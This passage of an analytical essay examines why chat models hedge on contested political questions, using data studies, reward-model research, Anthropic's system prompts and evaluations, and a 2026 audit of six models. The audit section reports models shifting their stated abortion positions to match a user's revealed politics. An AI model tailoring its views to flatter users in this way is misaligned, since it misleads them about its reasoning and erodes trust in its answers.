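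The answers of two versions of OLMo, an earlier release than OLMo 3, correlated fairly well with their pretraining data, at 0.57 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 after preference training. Most models' answers had no significant correlation with the opinions of Americans surveyed about the same cases. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with OLMo's post-training data either.

That last result could have missed an effect of post-training data. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the SFT data, and only 10 had any in UltraFeedback, the preference data. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a relationship as strong as the one between OLMo and its pretraining data might not have reached significance. Ceron and colleagues found strong correlations using thousands of politically engaged documents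 from OLMo 3's SFT and DPO data, so their result is better evidence about political lean.

Neither study contradicts the finding that SFT on WildChat made models more neutral. Xu and colleagues couldn't observe hedging because their models had to pick one of two sides. Even if post-training data contains very few partisan documents, its balanced documents could still teach a model to hedge.

### Rewarding a side and rewarding balance

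Preference optimization depends on how raters and reward models score responses, and here too researchers have studied political lean more than balance. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, although the pattern reversed on taxation.

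The researchers also trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the political content they found in the training data. These models scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases. So a reward model may acquire a political preference even if nobody asks raters about politics. The cause is unclear, and the three open reward models are now old.

A preference for the left doesn't imply a preference against hedging. Suppose a reference model gives a left-leaning answer about immigration 47.5% of the time, a right-leaning one just as often, and a balanced one 5% of the time. The left-leaning answer earns a reward of 1 and the right-leaning one 0. With *β* at 0.5, the reweighting formula from the mathematics of preference optimization gives these shares after ideal training:

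| Reward for the balanced answer | Left | Right | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 4% | 65% |

In every row, left-leaning answers are about seven times as common as right-leaning ones, even though one reward model nearly eliminates hedging and another makes it the usual answer. This may help explain how a chat model can hedge most of the time and still lean left whenever it has to pick a side. Fulay and colleagues compared only one-sided statements, so their test would give the same result for all three reward models.

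*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a way to measure balance called maximum equal approval. Researchers would ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, score each answer by its lowest approval rate from any side, and pick the one with the highest score. A partisan answer approved by 90% of one side and 20% of the other would score 20%, so it would lose to a balanced answer approved by 75% and 70%, which would score 70%. Developers could train a reward model on such surveys, and it would favour fair summaries over both advocacy and refusal.

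There is some evidence that ordinary users would support this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and more of them trusted the answers when the models were prompted to be neutral. But people who say they trust a neutral answer might still choose a persuasive one when rating answers for an AI company. The training experiments with UltraFeedback are evidence against a preference for neutrality, since they made models slightly less neutral. How much raters favor hedging probably depends on their instructions. A direct test would have both raters and reward models judge a balanced answer against a one-sided answer of similar length and quality.

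### Counting hedged text

Bhatia and colleagues counted neutral answers in fine-tuning data, but Ceron and colleagues' results can't be used to measure how much pretraining text hedges. Even a small share of hedging documents among those labelled neutral could matter. About 445,000 of the documents sampled from Dolma 3 were labelled neutral, and about 28,000 leaned left or right. If 1% of the neutral documents presented several sides of a contested issue, there would be roughly one such document for every six left- or right-leaning ones. A base model trained on that mixture would have plenty of examples of hedging to learn from, even if it seldom hedged by default.

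Researchers could estimate the real share without training a model by taking the neutral documents from Ceron and colleagues' samples and labelling those that present more than one side. Xu and colleagues may already have useful data, because they averaged scores that Llama 3 70B gave to individual documents. The 72 documents they found in OLMo's pretraining data on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an affirmative-action case, averaged 3.12 out of 5. The individual scores would show whether most of these documents were neutral or whether supporting and opposing ones nearly cancelled out.

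Encyclopaedias and textbooks qualify what they say on almost every subject, so a count of hedged text on contested topics would have to be compared with a count on uncontested ones. The strongest version of the amplification account holds only if writers hedge more often about abortion than about cooking.

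## How much of the hedging comes from the system prompt

A developer can also get balanced answers without further training by asking for them in the system prompt. Several chat models avoid taking a position on abortion even without that instruction, so the prompt can't be the only cause of the hedging. How much it adds is harder to work out. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes the prompts for its Claude apps and has tested some models with and without them.

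### What Anthropic tells Claude about contested topics

*The Claude 3 system prompt, explained* (Willison, 2024), a short blog post, quotes the instructions that Anthropic was using in March 2024. Claude was supposed to help users express widely held views even if it disagreed, and then hedge by discussing broader perspectives. On controversial topics, it was supposed to give objective information without "implying that there are reasonable perspectives on both sides", which is another form of hedging.

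By April 2026, the prompt had a separate section on even-handedness. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, covers three situations relevant to hedging. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude should make the best case that the position's defenders would make, then end with opposing perspectives, even if it agrees with the essay. When a user asks for its opinion on a live political debate, Claude can decline to share one and give a fair overview instead. When a user demands a yes or no on a contested issue, Claude can give a longer answer and explain why a short one wouldn't be appropriate.

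Anthropic used the same rules in fewer words in its July system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By 9 November, it had added several paragraphs about politicians and voting (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Some of the new rules limit hedging. If a user asks where a candidate stands, Claude should describe the candidate's record and leave out what critics and supporters say unless asked. If the user asks whether the candidate is right, Claude should answer in full, add the strongest opposing arguments in a few sentences, and give no verdict of its own on anything truly contested. Anthropic also uses this prompt to ask Claude to keep all disclaimers and caveats brief.

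The prompt therefore includes instructions to hedge more in some places and less in others. Removing the whole prompt would show only their net effect, which could be small even if individual instructions have large effects.

### The consumer app and the API

These prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies and researchers use to send text to the model from their own software. API customers write their own system prompt or leave it out. Anthropic says they don't have to follow its standards for political balance and can configure Claude to reflect their own values, as long as they comply with its usage policy. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic encourages them to copy its even-handedness instructions or write something similar.

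Two people can therefore ask Claude the same question about immigration, one in the app and one through a company's customer-service bot, and get different amounts of hedging from the same weights. Researchers can also use the API to test a commercial model without its consumer app's instructions. They still can't rule out hidden filters or text added on the developer's servers, so open-weight models are better for this purpose.

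### Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation

Anthropic tested six chat models in November 2025, four with a system prompt and two without. The 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts described earlier cover 150 topics, mainly from US politics. They include nine types of task, among them persuasive essays, stories, jokes, assessments of evidence and questions such as "would you support…".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. Even-handedness is whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. "Opposing perspectives" is Anthropic's name for the hedging measure described earlier.

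| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first reported Sonnet 4.5's rate of opposing perspectives as 28%, then corrected it to 35% eleven days later. It also warns that results can vary between runs.

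### Why even-handedness isn't hedging

Hedging is a property of a single reply, while even-handedness depends on how two replies compare. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of gun control and another asks for an essay against it. A model that writes two forceful, well-sourced essays with no caveats is even-handed and doesn't hedge. A model that fills both essays with counterarguments is also even-handed, but it hedges both times. If it adds counterarguments to only one essay, it isn't even-handed.

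Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness without a system prompt, so a chat model doesn't need one to treat the two sides alike. That doesn't show that Gemini hedges, since it acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4, which had by far the worst score for even-handedness.

Anthropic's later models show the same thing. Anthropic reports that, with the public prompt applied, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored within about a percentage point of each other on even-handedness, but Sonnet 5 presented opposing perspectives at nearly twice the rate of Sonnet 4.6.

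The choice of grader can blur the distinction between hedging and even-handedness. In the appendix to the 2025 evaluation, Anthropic describes pairs in which one reply said only that the issue is complex and people disagree about it. GPT-5 sometimes graded such pairs as even-handed, while Claude marked them down because the reply hadn't done what the user asked. With GPT-5 as the grader, an empty hedge could therefore improve a model's score for even-handedness.

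"Opposing perspectives" is the better measure of hedging, but the opinion questions are the only task type Anthropic describes that is close to "Should abortion be legal?" Separate results for those questions would be more useful here than the overall average.

### Why six models can't separate the prompt from training

Of the six models, each of the four with system prompts acknowledged opposing views more often than either of the two without. If prompts made no difference and all rankings were equally likely, this would happen one time in 15, or about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because two of the four are Claude models with the same developer and much the same training.

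The bigger problem is that Anthropic ran each model in only one condition. Grok 4's 34% could mean that Grok hedges 34% of the time by default and the prompt adds nothing, but it could equally mean that Grok hedges 10% of the time by default and the prompt adds 24 points. Anthropic didn't test Grok without its prompt or GPT-5 with one, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

The models also differed in their reasoning settings: Grok ran with extended reasoning on, Claude with it off, and GPT-5 and Gemini with it set low. A system prompt also doesn't necessarily tell a model to be balanced, since it may deal mainly with formatting or product information. The two Claude models differed by 11 points even though both ran with Anthropic's latest prompt, so something other than the prompt must affect the rate.

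To separate the causes, researchers would have to run the same model with and without its prompt, and do the same with its base model. Here is an invented example of what they might find:

| Share of answers that hedge | No system prompt | Prompt asking for balance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 20% |
| Chat model | 90% | 97% |

In this example, alignment training adds 85 points without a system prompt and 77 with one. The prompt adds 15 points to the base model and 7 to the chat model. Each cause's contribution depends on whether the other is present, so there is no single correct way to divide the hedging between them.

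The prompt's effect on the chat model is also small partly because that model already hedges 90% of the time without the prompt, which leaves little room for an increase. The prompt raises the chat model's odds of hedging from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1, a 3.6-fold increase, compared with 4.75-fold for the base model. Measured in odds, the prompt's effect on the chat model is nearly as large as its effect on the base model.

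The experiment would need two controls. A base model may ignore any instruction, so researchers should also ask it for something unrelated, such as answers in rhyme, to test whether it can follow instructions at all. Any long prompt might change a model's behaviour, so they should also compare the request for balance with a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention politics.

### Claude with and without its prompt

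Anthropic ran part of this experiment for its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, testing the model on the 1,350 pairs with the claude.ai system prompt and with no system prompt. Anthropic says the first test shows what consumers will encounter and the second shows the model's baseline.

With the system prompt, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Both models had a system prompt, so the gap between them isn't the effect of having one. But Anthropic says the increase occurred on claude.ai "specifically", whereas refusals fell both with and without the prompt. If training had simply made Opus 5 more inclined to add caveats, the rate should have risen without the prompt too.

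More likely, Opus 5 is better at following the instruction to end a persuasive essay with opposing perspectives. Anthropic may also have changed the wording of the prompt between the two models. In either case, the increase would depend on the prompt as well as the weights. This conclusion is tentative because Anthropic doesn't report in its discussion how much the rate changed without the prompt.

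Even-handedness, by contrast, improved most without the system prompt, mainly on tasks such as persuasive essays. Opus 4.8 had been more likely to treat one side more fully or attach disclaimers to only one side's essay. Perhaps the claude.ai prompt had already corrected some of this in Opus 4.8, leaving less room for improvement on the app.

Anthropic's safety tests give a clearer idea of how much a system prompt can change the behaviour of the same weights. These are results for Opus 5:

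| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations involving child safety | 86% | 99% |
| Harmless replies to risky single messages about disordered eating | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| Refusal of harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm | 0.09% | 0.45% |

The prompt made the most difference where the model's default behaviour was weakest. Its effect on conversations about self-harm is probably larger than a typical prompt's, because Anthropic had rewritten the prompt to fix problems found in testing. The margins of error for those conversations are also wide, at about nine points in each configuration. Still, the prompt improved one behaviour by around 20 points, so a prompt could plausibly have a similar effect on caveats in political essays.

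### Models that hedge without being told to

For plain questions, the best evidence is Timoneda's September 2026 audit of six chat models, which covered 7,500 conversations. He reached GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 through their APIs and ran three open-weight models locally. He says the input at each turn was the conversation so far, with no instruction to be neutral.

In one version, the user starts with "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran this conversation 50 times with each model. Two language models classified each answer by whether it took a position, and they agreed on 93.9% of all the answers in the audit. The first column of figures gives the share of answers that took no position. The second gives the same share when conversations in which the user had first revealed a political identity are also included.

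| Model | No position, identity not stated | No position, all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |

The answers without a position include balanced surveys, which are a form of hedging. Gemma, for example, answered the first question at length with both sides of the debate, and under pressure said that the question has no objective answer.

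If hedging came from the system prompt, a chat model without one would rarely hedge. On abortion, that is badly wrong for five of these six models. The results for Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek are the strongest evidence, because a model running on a researcher's own machine can't receive hidden instructions from the developer's servers. Its chat template might still insert a short default message, so a careful replication would publish the full input. Llama 3.1's hedged completions and the neutral models that Bhatia and colleagues trained are also evidence against the system-prompt explanation.

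The claude.ai prompt can't make Claude hedge more often on this question, since Claude took no position in any of the answers on which the judges agreed. The prompt could still change how Claude hedges, for instance by discouraging it from denying that it has opinions. In essays, by contrast, the prompt could add many more caveats than Claude includes by default.

GPT-5.5, the exception, almost always took a position, though Timoneda counts a moderate view as a position if the model endorses it as its own. On his scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its first answers averaged 6.79. If ChatGPT hedges on the same question with the same model, its system prompt or another part of the product would be a likely cause. Comparing answers from the app and the API would be a simple test.

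Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza. When the user hadn't stated a preference, Claude declined to give a view only 3% of the time, so its silence on abortion isn't a general reluctance to express opinions. The judges counted between 89% and 97% of the open-weight models' first answers about pizza as taking no position. The judges often disagreed about those answers, and Timoneda bases no claim on them, but the answers suggest that part of these models' hedging is a general habit, as it seemed to be when Llama 3.1 answered a question about steak. Habit doesn't explain all of it, because Gemma took a position on pizza in 121 of 150 conversations once the user had revealed whether they cared about the subject, but never took one on abortion, whoever was asking.

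### How the user's identity changes the answer

In most of Timoneda's conversations, the user sends seven messages before the test question. The user's views on abortion range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, while the rest of the script stays the same. Varying these views changes both how often the models hedge and what they say when they don't.

Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users, or 35%, but in about 3% of answers to everyone else. Some of those positions were pro-choice and some were anti-abortion. Mistral instead hedged more with conservative users. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, but its average position ranged from 8.40 for strongly liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek's positions varied more, from 8.21 to 0.09. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals answers closer to the middle, with averages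 between 0.07 and 4.05.

The models other than GPT-5.5 usually took no position, so their averages are based on few answers. The users who got an answer may also differ between groups in ways that distort the comparison. When Timoneda allowed for this, the apparent shift in Claude's stance on abortion was no longer reliable. Claude's 35% is more reliable because it is a direct count of how often the model answered, but it applies only to abortion. On Catalan independence, Claude took no position in 96% of its responses, and the user's identity made no difference.

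The models could also be partisan before the test question. Two judges scored their replies to the user's opening statements, with 5 meaning no lean. With strongly liberal users, Gemma's replies averaged 6.04, 6.54 and 7.03 over the first three statements, then dropped back to 5.05. Gemma then took no position when the user asked for one. Its hedging on abortion seems to depend on a direct request for its view, since the topic alone didn't stop it from sympathising with the user. This fits the earlier point that a model can respond in different ways after detecting a contested topic.

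The system prompt did not change during any of this, so a few friendly messages from the user can apparently weaken a trained habit of hedging. Timoneda attributes this kind of agreement with the user to preference optimization, since raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. If he is right, preference optimization may train a model both to hedge when the user's views are unknown and to hedge less once the user reveals them.

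In the voting guidance of its November 2026 prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to treat information about a user's party or ideology as context and to treat all users the same way. The audit tested an earlier Claude model without the app's prompt, so it can't show whether the new rule would bring Claude's 35% rate closer to its rate for other users. Anthropic could check by running Timoneda's script with and without the prompt.

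### Whether a prompt can override the trained default

Removing the system prompt shows what a model does by default. To find out how firm that default is, researchers also have to give the model a conflicting instruction, such as "State which side you find more convincing." A model that hedges every time without a system prompt might still stop when an operator tells it to.

Some evidence suggests that prompts can override political defaults. Timoneda cites an audit by Bućan and colleagues in which the persona in the system prompt, not the choice of model, determined the answers to a political questionnaire. However, a model that answers as a conservative voter is playing a role, and it might still decline to give a view of its own. Liu and colleagues also showed in their override experiments that whether a prompt overrides the default can depend on the model's training history.

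Anthropic lets API customers configure Claude to reflect their own perspectives, which suggests that the company regards hedging as a default for operators to adjust. But character training may have made the habit too strong for a single sentence in the system prompt to remove completely.

It can be difficult to tell a change of prompt from a change of model. xAI, for example, publishes Grok's system prompt and can revise it without retraining anything, so when Grok's political answers change, either could be responsible. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that Grok 4.3 no longer moved toward liberal users on abortion but still moved toward conservative ones, while its average position stayed about the same. If he ran both releases the same way as the rest of the audit, an edit to the consumer app's prompt can't explain the difference, and the newer model's training is the likelier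 cause.
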